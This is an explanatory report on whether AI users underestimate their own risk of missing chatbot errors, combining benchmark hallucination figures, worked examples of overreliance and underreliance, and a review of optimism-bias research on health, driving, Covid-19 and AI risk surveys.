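# Unrealistic optimism about AI errors and the calibration of user trust

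## Three questions about AI errors: how often they happen, whether they will happen to me, and what I do about them

Unrealistic optimism means expecting a better outcome for oneself than the facts justify. Psychologists know it best from health and driving, where people tend to rate their own risk of an illness or a crash below that of others. Something similar may happen with chatbots and other AI systems, which sometimes give wrong answers, often in the same confident prose as the right ones. A user may accept that AI makes mistakes and still expect those mistakes to harm somebody else. If many users think this way, that could explain why they accept answers they ought to check. It would also make it harder to calibrate their trust, that is, to match it to what the systems can do.

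Suppose an office worker says over lunch that chatbots make things up. Back at her desk, she asks one how much notice her firm must give to end a supplier's contract. The reply sounds right, and she pastes it into an email to her manager without opening the contract.

Several states of mind could explain why her remark and her email look inconsistent. She may think that errors are very rare, perhaps one in five hundred answers. She may think they are much more common but expect to notice them. Or she may know that this answer could be wrong and that she would not notice, and send it anyway because her manager's meeting starts in four minutes. A warning that AI makes mistakes could help if she thinks errors are very rare, but in the other two cases she already knows that it does.

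This section distinguishes three concepts. A *general belief* is a person's belief about how often AI systems err, without reference to her own use. A *personal risk belief* is her belief about the chance that she will miss an AI error and be harmed by it. *Reliance* is accepting or acting on a system's output.

A person's answer to one of these questions can change while the other answers stay the same. After reading a news story about a chatbot's mistake, the office worker might raise her estimate of how often chatbots err but conclude only that other people should read more carefully. If she took a quiz with planted errors and caught three in ten, she would change her opinion of her own ability to catch errors, but not her opinion of chatbots. And if her employer made her attach a source to every factual claim, she would send fewer unchecked answers even though neither opinion had changed.

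### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers Lee and See of research on how people work with automatic systems, distinguishes trust from reliance, two things that everyday speech treats as one. Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. To trust a system is to expect that it will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. They place trust and reliance in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

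Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and confidence in one's own skill can also keep people from acting on their trust. With chatbots, lack of time tends to increase reliance instead, because getting an answer takes seconds and checking it takes longer. A hurried user can therefore rely on an answer despite distrusting it.

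People's trust in an AI system and their reliance on it do not always change together. Zhou, Tu and colleagues, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), cite an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. Warnings may lower trust without changing behaviour. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people accepted and what they checked.

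### The chance that an error gets through

For a single use of an AI system, the personal risk comes down to a product of two numbers:

**chance of an undetected error = error rate × chance of missing the error**

The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong. The chance of missing an error is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, either because she checked and found nothing wrong or because she didn't check.

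Suppose that 10% of AI answers are wrong, and that a user knows this. She thinks other people miss 70% of the errors they meet, while she misses only 20%. She therefore estimates the risk of missing an error at 7% per answer for other people and 2% for herself. If she too misses 70%, her own risk is 7%, and she has underestimated it by a factor of 3.5. Better information about how often AI errs would not have helped her, because she already knew the error rate.

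*Comparative optimism* means rating one's own risk below that of similar people, as the user in this example does when she estimates 2% for herself and 7% for others. She may be right, since some people are better at spotting errors and her risk could be 2%. *Absolute optimism* means rating one's own risk or performance as better than a measured outcome shows it to be. Someone would have to count the errors she misses to establish that she is optimistic in this sense.

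Either kind of optimism can occur without the other. Suppose everybody misses 70% of errors. A user who thinks that everybody, herself included, misses 20% shows absolute optimism but no comparative optimism. Another user who correctly thinks that he misses 70%, but believes that other people miss every error, is comparatively optimistic even though he is accurate about himself. On a survey that asks people to compare themselves with their peers, his answers would look the same as those of somebody who overestimates his own skill.

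A user can be optimistic about either factor. She may underestimate the error rate because she thinks that her questions are easier than most, that she words them better, or that she pays for a better model. Say she accepts that she misses 70% of errors but believes that only 3% of the answers she receives are wrong, when the true figure is 10%. She then estimates her risk at 2.1%, almost the same as before, but through a different mistake. If she makes both mistakes, her estimate falls to 0.6%, which understates her risk nearly twelvefold.

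On the side of missing errors, two familiar findings from psychology would predict optimism. The *better-than-average effect* is the tendency of most people to rate their own skill above that of the average person, and spotting a false statement is a skill. *Third-person perception* is the belief that a message or medium influences other people more than oneself, so that a smooth but false answer would take in the neighbours. There are also duller ways to get the number wrong, which involve no flattering view of oneself:

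- **Forgetting how seldom one checks.** The chance of missing an error equals one minus the product of two shares: the share of answers one checks, and the share of errors that a check catches. A user who catches 80% of errors when she looks, but looks at only three answers in eight, catches 30% of all errors and misses 70%. (This supposes that she has no sense of which answers need a look.) Asked how good she is at catching errors, she might honestly report the 80%. *Automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, lowers the share she looks at and leaves her skill intact.
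- **Thinking of the wrong errors.** Suppose that of every ten errors she meets, two fall in her own field, where she misses 20%, and eight fall elsewhere, where she misses 80%. Overall she misses 68%. If the examples that come to mind are from her own field, she will say 20%, and for those examples she will be right.

Missed errors vary in how much damage they do, from very little for a wrong date in a note to a friend to possibly a great deal for a wrong dose of a medicine. A full account would therefore also multiply by the chance that a missed error causes harm, and people can be too optimistic about that chance as well.

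Whether it is a mistake to leave an answer unchecked also depends on how much damage an error would do. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking saves 4.8 minutes on average, slightly less than it takes, so a user with accurate beliefs would skip it. If fixing the error would take an eight-hour working day, checking saves 38 minutes on average, and the user should check. The office worker's unchecked email is therefore only weak evidence of optimism unless we know what she believed and what was at stake.

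### Why less trust is not calibration

If people rely on AI too much, making them trust it less may not solve the problem. An example with 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, shows why.

User A accepts nearly every answer, including 77 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. User B takes warnings seriously but rejects 40 answers at random, 32 of them right and 8 wrong. User C rejects 20 answers, 5 of them right and 15 wrong.

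*Overreliance* means accepting wrong output, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct output. The overreliance rate is the share of the 20 wrong answers that a user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of the 80 right answers that a user rejects.

| User | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
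| A | 77 | 3 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 4% |
| B | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 6% |

B uses the system less but has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. Of the 60 answers B accepts, 12 are wrong, the same one in five as in the original set. A study that reported only overreliance would still score B as a success, because B's overreliance fell from 90% to 60%. Zhou and colleagues raise this worry about real interventions, noting that lower trust may lead people to avoid AI altogether.

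B accepts six fewer wrong answers than A but loses 29 more right ones, so B is better off than A only if accepting a wrong answer does nearly five times as much harm as losing a right one. That might be true for a question about medicines, but it surely isn't for a restaurant recommendation. C does better than B however much harm each kind of mistake does. If B checked the 40 answers instead of discarding them, and the checks were sound, B would keep the 32 right ones but spend time on the checking.

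*Calibrated reliance* means accepting right output and rejecting or checking wrong output, and of these users C comes closest to it. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for a match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable the system is. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a user knows that the system is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 of 100 answers, choosing them blindly. On average he accepts 64 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so his overreliance is 80% even though his trust matches the system's accuracy. C also accepts 80 answers, but only 5 of them are wrong, entirely because C is better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

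It was clear long before chatbots that trusting automation too much or too little could do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

### How often current systems err

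AI has no single error rate. The rate depends on the model, the question, and whether the model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that is useful for measuring this last factor. Its factual questions cover subjects including health, law, business and software. A model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer.

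News reports often repeat this benchmark's "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis, on its page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The calculation excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, not among all questions.

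The hallucination rate can mislead in both directions because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly at the other ten would have a rate of 100%. A model that got ten right, got nine wrong and declined the other 81 would have a rate of 10%, though nearly half of the answers it gave were false. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. On the first version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard had a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with a rate of 1%.

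A model's accuracy lets us calculate something closer to the error rate in the formula. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published by Artificial Analysis on 28 October 2026, reports results for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 is calculated from the firm's figures, as are the last two columns below, which exclude partial answers.

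| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 answers attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17 | 21 |

So a hallucination rate of 50% corresponds to about one wrong answer in five, the same proportion as in the 100-answer example. Models differ widely. A user who moved from Argon to Opus 5.5 and checked answers no more than before would see about five times as many false statements among the answers to questions of this kind, and also get answers to many questions that Argon declines.

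Models that know more don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% in November, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

These figures overstate how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis explained that when it revised the benchmark in October 2026, it removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to separate the models. The remaining questions are harder than most of what people ask. The benchmark also tests factual recall, and a chatbot that can search the web may do better. But the benchmark does not capture every kind of fault. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. Such omissions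 are hard for users to spot because there is no false sentence to notice.

General beliefs about AI errors also go out of date quickly. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best score was 4.8, on a scale where 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers and 100 is a perfect score. Eleven months later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on the harder set of questions. Someone who still holds a view of chatbots from 2025 may now overestimate the error rate, and may also overestimate their own chance of catching the errors that remain.

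Even an up-to-date average error rate is a poor guide to whether the next answer will be right. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged" because they excelled at expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. A human adviser who succeeds at difficult tasks can probably handle easy ones too. A user who assumes the same of AI will underestimate the error rate on the simple tasks she sees least reason to check.

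## Surveys of health and driving risk, and the dispute over what they show

The finding that people rate their own risk below that of others comes from questionnaires. Researchers usually took the answers as evidence of a bias in judgement, but since 2011 some psychologists have argued that the questions themselves produce much of the effect. The same dispute applies to any survey that asks AI users these questions about AI errors.

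### Two ways of asking

With the *direct question*, a person compares herself with others in a single rating. *Are Comparative Risk Judgments Consistent Across Time and Events?* (Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega, 2003) analysed a survey in which students in Los Angeles rated their chance of getting a drinking problem against that of the typical student of their gender at their university, on a scale from 1 (much less) through 4 (the same) to 7 (much more). With the *indirect question*, a person rates her own risk and the average person's separately, and the researcher subtracts the first rating from the second.

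One person's answer rarely proves unrealistic optimism, because that person's risk may really be low. A non-smoker who rates her risk of lung cancer below average, for example, is probably right. Researchers therefore look at a group's average answer. If the group is typical of the people its members compare themselves with, their true differences from the average cancel out, and their answers should average "the same". If the average falls on the "less" side, at least one member has apparently been too optimistic, though researchers can't tell who.

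In their review of the field, *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001) point out that the direct question can't show whether people have changed their view of their own risk or of other people's. The difference matters for prevention. If a group's average answer moves from "less" to "the same" after a health campaign, its members may think they are in more danger than before, or they may only think other people are in less. In the second case, they may have no new reason to take precautions. Only separate ratings of the two risks can show which belief changed.

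### Students, residents of New Jersey and drivers

The standard method goes back to the psychologist Neil Weinstein, who asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' (*Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, 1980). On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. In a second study, Weinstein tested whether people overlook what others have in their favour. One group listed the factors that affected their own chances of eight events, and another group read these lists before making their estimates. Reading the lists reduced the second group's optimism but did not eliminate it.

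Students may think they are unusually safe because they are young, so Weinstein (1987), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, used a mailed questionnaire to collect ratings of 32 hazards from a random sample of 296 people in central New Jersey. He found comparative optimism in both sexes and at every age, education and occupational level, and found that people often became too optimistic when they judged their future risk from past experience. AI users who judge risk this way could be badly misled, because they cannot remember errors they did not notice.

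The best-known result about driving comes from the Swedish researcher Ola Svenson, who surveyed psychology students in the United States and Sweden in 1981. According to Science Serving Society, a website that carries a textbook on traffic safety, he gathered each group in a room, pointed out that one of them had to be the safest driver and one the least safe, and asked each student to estimate their own rank. 88% of the American group and 77% of the Swedish group placed themselves in the safer half. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) reported a preregistered replication with results consistent with Svenson's.

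Svenson's use of a ranking matters because most drivers can be better than the mean. If ten drivers in a hundred have one crash each in a year and the others have none, ninety have fewer crashes than the mean of 0.1. But only half of a group can be in its safer half, so at least 38 of every 100 American students had placed themselves too high.

That conclusion assumes they all meant the same thing by "safe". One driver may think of how rarely she speeds and another of how quickly he brakes, and both may be right by their own standards. Svenson did not compare the rankings with crash records. He also measured the better-than-average effect, which concerns skill, and a driver who thinks she is safer than most can still expect someone else to hit her.

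### Covid-19

Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, asked 8,696 Dutch-speaking adults, nearly all in Belgium, to compare their Covid-19 risks with those of the average person of their age and gender between April and June 2020. On a scale where 0 means "the same" and 2 is the most optimistic answer, participants averaged 0.58 for catching the virus or passing it on, and 0.26 for how ill it would make them. They thought people had much more control over infection than over the severity of the illness, which accounted for part of the difference between the two scores.

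Some of their answers followed real differences in risk. People with a health condition that made Covid-19 more dangerous were pessimistic about severity, averaging −0.29, while people without one averaged 0.46. People who had probably had the disease were less optimistic than others about infection (0.45 against 0.60) but more optimistic about severity (0.33 against 0.25), which makes sense if their own illness had been mild. Selection may explain some of the remaining optimism, because Hoorens and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and the news, and people who volunteer for a survey about Covid-19 may really be more careful than the average person of their age.

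One-time surveys cannot show whether comparative optimism lasts. Izydorczak, Antoniuk and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias*, surveyed the same 120 employees of a telecommunications company in Wrocław, Poland, 16 times between March 2020 and March 2021, and nobody dropped out. They used the indirect question, with a scale from 1 (infection is impossible) to 11 (infection is certain). On average, the employees rated their own risk at 4.77 and other people's at 6.18. The gap was statistically significant in 13 of the 16 rounds.

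The two ratings were equal in 50.5% of the answers, while 36.5% of answers were optimistic and 13.1% were pessimistic. A group can therefore show clear comparative optimism on average even when its most common answer is "the same as everybody else".

The gap barely changed with daily cases and deaths, but it widened when the Polish government tightened restrictions. Izydorczak and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people comfort themselves when they feel threatened. But these employees were programmers who worked from home for most of the year, so they had good reason to think they were safer than average, perhaps especially during a lockdown.

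### Why people might rate their own risk as lower

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may be at work:

- **Perceived control.** People think that they take precautions which others neglect. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite an analysis of 21 studies in which the correlation between perceived control and comparative optimism was 0.49, a large effect by the standards of psychology.
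- **A careless stereotype.** "The average person" is vague enough for people to picture somebody who takes foolish risks, and almost anyone looks safe by comparison.
- **Lack of experience.** People who have never suffered a misfortune find it hard to imagine themselves as its victims.
- **Self-protection.** Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and well being*, argued that unrealistic optimism belongs to a family of flattering illusions that may be good for mental health. On this view people believe that they are safe partly because they want to be.

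Only the last of these causes involves a wish to feel safe. The others are mistakes that better information might correct. Harris and other critics would reserve the word "optimism" for beliefs distorted by such a wish. The cause matters less for prevention than whether people underestimate their own risk, because a user who fails to catch an AI error suffers the same harm whether she was vain or uninformed.

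The first three causes seem likely to apply to AI errors. A user can check an answer, which gives her a sense of control. News stories about people who trusted a chatbot too much provide the stereotype of a careless user. She may also have little experience of discovering that she was misled, because she never learns about many of the errors she misses. This is a prediction from research on other risks, and only studies of AI users can test it.

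### What changes the gap

Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd looked for studies that had collected two separate ratings and reported them separately. They found few, but those few show that similar changes in the gap can come from different beliefs:

| Condition | Rating of own risk | Rating of others' risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past experience of the event | Rises | Does not change | Narrows |
| Low perceived control | Rises | Rises a little in some studies | Narrows |
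| Anxiety | Rises | Rises a little in some studies | Narrows |
| Feedback expected soon | Rises | Does not change | Narrows |
| Comparison with a close friend instead of the average person | Does not change | Falls in three of four studies | Narrows |
| Happy mood | Does not change | Rises | Widens |
| Going over one's own precautions | Falls (one study) | Does not change | Widens |

In the clearest experiment on feedback, researchers told students that they would be tested for a medical condition called TAA deficiency. When the students expected the result in three or four weeks, they rated themselves less likely than the average student to have the condition. Then the researchers announced that the results would arrive in a few moments. Students who believed that the condition was serious raised their own risk to that of the average student, but did not change their rating of the average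 student. Anxiety accounted for the entire shift. Chatbot users are rarely in this position, because nobody is about to tell them which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

Experiencing a hazard can have a lasting effect on people's optimism about that hazard without making them less optimistic about others. Helweg-Larsen surveyed students in Los Angeles eight times in the months after the Northridge earthquake of 1994, and Shepperd and colleagues later reanalysed her data. In all eight surveys, the students did not think they were less likely than others to be hurt in an earthquake, but they remained optimistic about the nine other events they were asked about, including injury in a fire or a flood. The sample shrank from 100 students to 24, so the later results are less reliable.

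A comparison of Danish and American students shows why the two ratings need to be separate. Both groups estimated the risk of unplanned pregnancy and sexually transmitted infection on a scale from 0 to 100. The Americans gave themselves 13 and the average student 47, while the Danes gave themselves 6 and the average student 14. The gap was 34 points for the Americans and 8 for the Danes, although the Americans rated their own risk higher than the Danes did. Both groups reported the same use of birth control. The Americans' gap was larger because they rated the average student's risk much higher. A single question asking students to compare their own risk with the average student's would have made the Americans look like the group that felt safer.

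Thinking harder about their own behaviour can also lead people to underestimate their risk. In a study of women in the US Marines, one group listed every time they had sex and what contraception they used, then estimated their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Their estimates were lower than those of women who made no list, and lower than the actual pregnancy rate among comparable Marines. Apparently they remembered the precautions better than the lapses.

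Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The studies of perceived control and past experience compared people who already differed in these factors, and when Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd wrote, nobody had published an experiment that changed either one. Shepperd and colleagues also note that a number of attempts to close the gap had failed.

### How accurate people can look optimistic

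Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note*, showed that unbiased people can give answers that look optimistic. This can happen when the scale is too short, the sample contains too few unlucky people, or people misjudge how common an event is.

If a mishap strikes 20% of people and everyone foresees their own fate, the average risk is 20%. The 80% who will escape the mishap have a risk of 0%, 20 points below the average, and the 20% who will suffer it have a risk of 100%, 80 points above the average. These differences cancel out: 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 80 = 0.

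Now give everybody a direct question with a scale from −3 to +3, on which one step stands for 20 points.

| Group | Share of people | Own risk | True difference from average | Correct answer | Highest or lowest answer allowed | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spared | 80% | 0% | −20 points | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Struck | 20% | 100% | +80 points | +4 | +3 | +3 |

The average answer is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2. A researcher using the usual test would report comparative optimism, even though everyone in the group had predicted their future perfectly.

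The problem gets worse as the event becomes rarer. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, give the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain develop. If the 6% answer +3 and everyone else answers −1, the average is −0.76. To bring the average to zero, the 6% would need to give an answer nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, which ordinary scales don't allow. A longer scale helps. Harris and colleagues cite a study that found less comparative optimism on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4.

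Even with an unlimited scale, a survey may by chance include too few of the people who will suffer the mishap. In samples of ten people from the same population, 38% contain fewer than two unlucky people and 32% contain more than two. If an event happens to 1% of people, about 60% of samples of 50 contain nobody who will suffer it, and all 50 participants can then truthfully say that their risk is below average.

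This second problem matters less than the first for the research as a whole. On an unlimited scale, the occasional sample with too many unlucky people shifts the result far enough in the other direction that the average over many surveys is still zero. Undersampling can mislead a reader of one small survey, but without a capped scale it cannot explain why so many surveys lean the same way.

The last problem, misjudging how common an event is, also affects the indirect question. People make errors when they guess an event's *base rate*, the share of the population it strikes. Guesses must fall between 0% and 100%, so guesses about rare events have more room to err upwards. On average, people therefore overestimate the base rates of rare events and underestimate those of common ones.

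To see what follows, return to the mishap that strikes 20% of people, but suppose that nobody can foresee it. Instead everybody knows whether he or she has a warning sign, such as a family history. Of the people whom the mishap will strike, 80% have the sign, and of the others, 20% do. In a population of 100, that makes 16 + 16 = 32 people with the sign and 68 without. If *b* is the base rate that people believe in, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

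**risk with the sign = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*))**

**risk without the sign = 0.2*b* / (0.2*b* + 0.8(1 − *b*))**

People who know that the base rate is 20% will put their own risk at 50% if they have the sign and at 6% if they don't. These estimates average 20% across the 100 people, so there is no gap. People who believe that the base rate is 30% will estimate 63% and 10%, which average 27%. Because they put the average person's risk at 30%, they look optimistic by 3 points, but on average they have *overestimated* their own risk by 7 points.

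All three problems push the average answer down for rare events. This should happen for good events as well as bad ones, so researchers can use rare good events to test the statistical explanation against wishful thinking. People who think wishfully should rate themselves more likely than others to win an award, but if the statistical explanation is right, they will rate themselves less likely, because most people never win one. Weinstein's original surveys could not settle the matter because his bad events were mostly rare and his good ones, such as owning a home, were fairly common, and both theories predict the same answers for such events.

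### Five studies that tried to remove the problem

Harris and colleagues put rare good events to the test with 102 female students at Cardiff University, who rated 40 events on a scale from −5 to +5. They took most of the events from Weinstein's list but made the good ones rarer. The students rated the bad events as less likely to happen to them than to the average student (−0.32), as in the classic surveys. But they also rated the good events as less likely to happen to them (−0.46). A few of the results show the pattern:

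| Event | Average comparison with other students | Estimated number of students in 100 who will experience it |
|---|---|---|
| Own a home | +1.28 | 72 |
| Start on a salary above £40,000 | −1.38 | 13 |
| Get lung cancer | −1.21 | 13 |
| Contract AIDS | −1.75 | 3 |
| Be injured in a road accident | +0.41 | 27 |

The students' estimates of how common each event was accounted for 58% of the variation between events. Once Harris and colleagues controlled for those estimates, how much the students wanted an event to happen explained no further variation. The students even thought themselves *more* likely than others to be injured on the road, which fits poorly with the popular idea that Svenson's drivers felt safe from crashes.

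This study cannot distinguish a statistical artefact from a real error called *egocentrism*. Egocentric people may notice, for example, that they are unlikely to get a rare disease but forget that everybody else is just as unlikely to get it. Like the artefact, this error produces low ratings for rare events of every kind. Harris and colleagues accept that their results also fit this explanation, but they reject the idea that a wish to be safe distorts people's estimates.

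In the other four studies they gave everybody the same information, so that any difference between estimates for oneself and for others would have to be a bias. They showed 96 students grids of black and white squares that stood for infected and clean hospital beds. Half estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and half estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. Students' estimates for themselves were slightly higher than those for Sarah, the opposite of optimism, but the difference was not significant.

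In an online study, 389 Americans estimated the likelihood of outcomes in two imaginary stories, one about losing $100 on a roll of dice and one about a container of poison falling near a city's water supply. Their estimates did not differ reliably between stories in which they were the victim and stories in which somebody else was. They gave higher estimates when the outcome was bad than when it was harmless, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency toward optimism.

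Harris and colleagues then used real money. They told 200 people on a London campus about a game in which a player draws a counter from a bag of six four times, putting it back each time, and loses £5 if the only red counter is drawn. People estimated the chance of drawing red at 46% when money was at stake and 37% when it was not. Their estimates did not differ by whether they or somebody else would play. The true chance is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 52%, so both groups guessed too low, and apparent absolute optimism can come from poor arithmetic. Some participants had not believed that the £5 was theirs, so Harris and colleagues ran the game again with clearer instructions and analysed the answers of 189 people. This time, those who stood to lose their own money gave higher estimates than those who judged somebody else's chances.

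These studies are good tests of wishful thinking about pure chance, but they are much less informative about risks that depend on what people do. Being careful can't change the outcome with a hospital bed or a bag of counters, so the studies leave out perceived control, which has one of the strongest links with comparative optimism in the older research. The chance of missing an AI error depends heavily on skill and effort, so users have plenty of room to overrate their own.

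### What the critics have not explained away

Weinstein, Shepperd, Klein and Waters answered the statistical objection in 2013. Harris and colleagues report that they doubted the artefacts had much effect in practice. They also pointed out that the objection applies only to comparisons made by groups, not to absolute optimism. Harris and colleagues accept the second point, but reply that most research has used such comparisons. A later summary by Weinstein and his colleagues, *A primer on unrealistic optimism* (2015), still describes the phenomenon as common, with well-established limits and various causes.

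The experiment on TAA deficiency gives the defenders a better argument than disputing the size of the artefacts does. The students rated their own risk higher when the results were about to arrive, although neither the scale nor the number of people with the condition had changed, so a capped scale cannot explain the rise. But the experiment does not show which rating was mistaken. The students may have been too optimistic at first, or fear may have made them too pessimistic at the end.

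Dricu, Bührer and colleagues (2018), in *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, dealt with rarity differently. They balanced the good and bad events for how common and controllable they were, how strongly people felt about them and how much experience people had of them. Participants still expected more good events than bad ones for a fictional character from their own social group, and the reverse for one from a group that people tend to look down on. So what people want can affect what they expect even when rarity cannot explain the difference. Since the characters were fictional, the result is only indirect evidence about how people judge their own risks.

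Comparing people's estimates with a measured risk avoids most of these difficulties. In *Correlates of unrealistic risk beliefs in a nationally representative sample*, Waters, Klein and colleagues (2011) used a survey of 14,426 American women to compare each woman's view of her breast-cancer risk with a risk calculated for her. They found that 43.8% were too optimistic, 12.3% too pessimistic and 34.5% about right. A capped comparison scale cannot explain why optimists outnumbered pessimists by more than three to one. However, the calculated risk is only an estimate, and a woman may know things about her health that it leaves out.

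In *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, McColl, Debin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 12,378 people in France, Italy, Switzerland and Britain at three points in early 2020. In February, the typical participant put their own risk of infection in the coming weeks at no more than 1%, which proved too low. By the beginning of April, the typical estimate was 10–20%, when about 5% of people in the first three countries and 15% in Britain had been infected. Absolute optimism had disappeared, but comparative optimism had grown because the typical estimate for other people had risen from 1% or less to more than 50%.

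The wording of the questions may have exaggerated this gap. McColl and colleagues asked participants about their own risk of catching the virus, but for others they asked how many people in 100 were "at risk" of catching it. Somebody who thinks everyone has a 10% chance of infection could answer 10% to the first question and 100 to the second without contradicting themselves. Even so, the result agrees with earlier studies that compared estimates with actual risks. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd concluded from those studies that people seem to overestimate the risk to others more than they underestimate their own.

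If AI users are like this, their comparative optimism is mainly a mistake about other people, and telling them that they too can be fooled may teach them little. Their optimism could still affect what they do if people take precautions according to how they compare with others. In McColl and colleagues' surveys, people who thought themselves safer than others were less likely to wear a mask, use hand gel or avoid people who looked ill, but no less likely to wash their hands often or avoid public transport. Surveys like these don't show whether the optimism or the behaviour came first. People who take precautions also have good reason to feel safer, which would produce the opposite pattern, so the effect of optimism on behaviour could be larger than the surveys suggest.

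### What a survey needs in order to show a real bias

A survey should ask people to rate their own risk and other people's risk separately, in identical words and on a scale from 0 to 100, because a single comparison can neither show which belief is wrong nor leave room for people at high risk. It should also define the comparison group and draw its participants from that group. The simplest way is to have participants compare themselves with each other, as Svenson did. Researchers should report how many people see no difference, as Izydorczak and colleagues did, and ask how common people think the event is and what precautions they take. To show wishful thinking in particular, the survey also needs to include good events that are as rare as the bad ones.

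Most importantly, researchers must measure what happens to the people who gave the ratings. This may take decades for heart disease, but it can take an afternoon for AI errors, because a researcher can give participants a set of answers, some of them wrong, and count how many wrong ones each person accepts.

Suppose that the members of a group of AI users each predict that they will accept 30% of the AI's wrong answers and that the group's average member will accept 60%. The two predictions cannot both be right, because if everyone accepted 30%, the average would also be 30%. If they go on to accept 60%, they were right about the group but underestimated their own rate by half. If they accept 30%, they predicted their own rate correctly and overestimated everyone else's. A questionnaire alone would show the same 30-point gap in both cases, but only in the first do the users need to learn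 about their own risk.

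## Surveys of how people rate AI risks to themselves and to others

Several surveys have found that people expect AI to harm others more than themselves, but almost none covered the risk of accepting a wrong answer from AI. Researchers have usually asked about AI's effect on people's lives in general, or about false messages that people create with AI and spread. A person can be exposed to one of these risks and safe from another. For example, a retired teacher who believes everything a chatbot tells her has no job to lose to AI, and someone who never uses a chatbot can still fall for a fake video.

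Someone's optimism about her job is therefore poor evidence that she underestimates her chance of missing an AI error. To learn anything about reliance on AI, we have to sort the surveys by the harm respondents were thinking of.

### Jobs and private life

The psychologist Paweł Muniak found a small gap between how people in Poland rated AI risks to themselves and to others. He analysed an online survey of 1,029 adults from September and October 2025 for SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastąpi AI* (roughly, "I'm not the one AI will replace"). The sample was representative of Poles by gender, age, education and place of residence. Respondents rated how likely the development of AI was to harm somebody's working or private life in the coming months or years, from 0 (completely impossible) to 100 (quite certain). They gave separate ratings for themselves or those closest to them, the average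 person in their town, the average citizen of their country, and the average person in the world.

Respondents rated the risk to a person in their town 1.2 points higher than the risk to themselves and those closest to them. The difference was 2.4 points for a fellow citizen and 3.7 points for a person anywhere in the world. These differences were statistically significant but tiny on a 100-point scale. Women's ratings averaged 4.9 points higher than men's, a larger gap than any of these.

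The wording may have hidden part of the gap. Respondents rated the risk to themselves or their family and friends, and harm to at least one of several people is more likely than harm to any particular one of them. If five people each had an independent 20% chance of being harmed by AI, the chance that at least one would be harmed would be 67%. Anyone who took the question literally should have rated this risk higher than the risk to a single person in town. On average, respondents rated it slightly lower, perhaps because most thought only of themselves.

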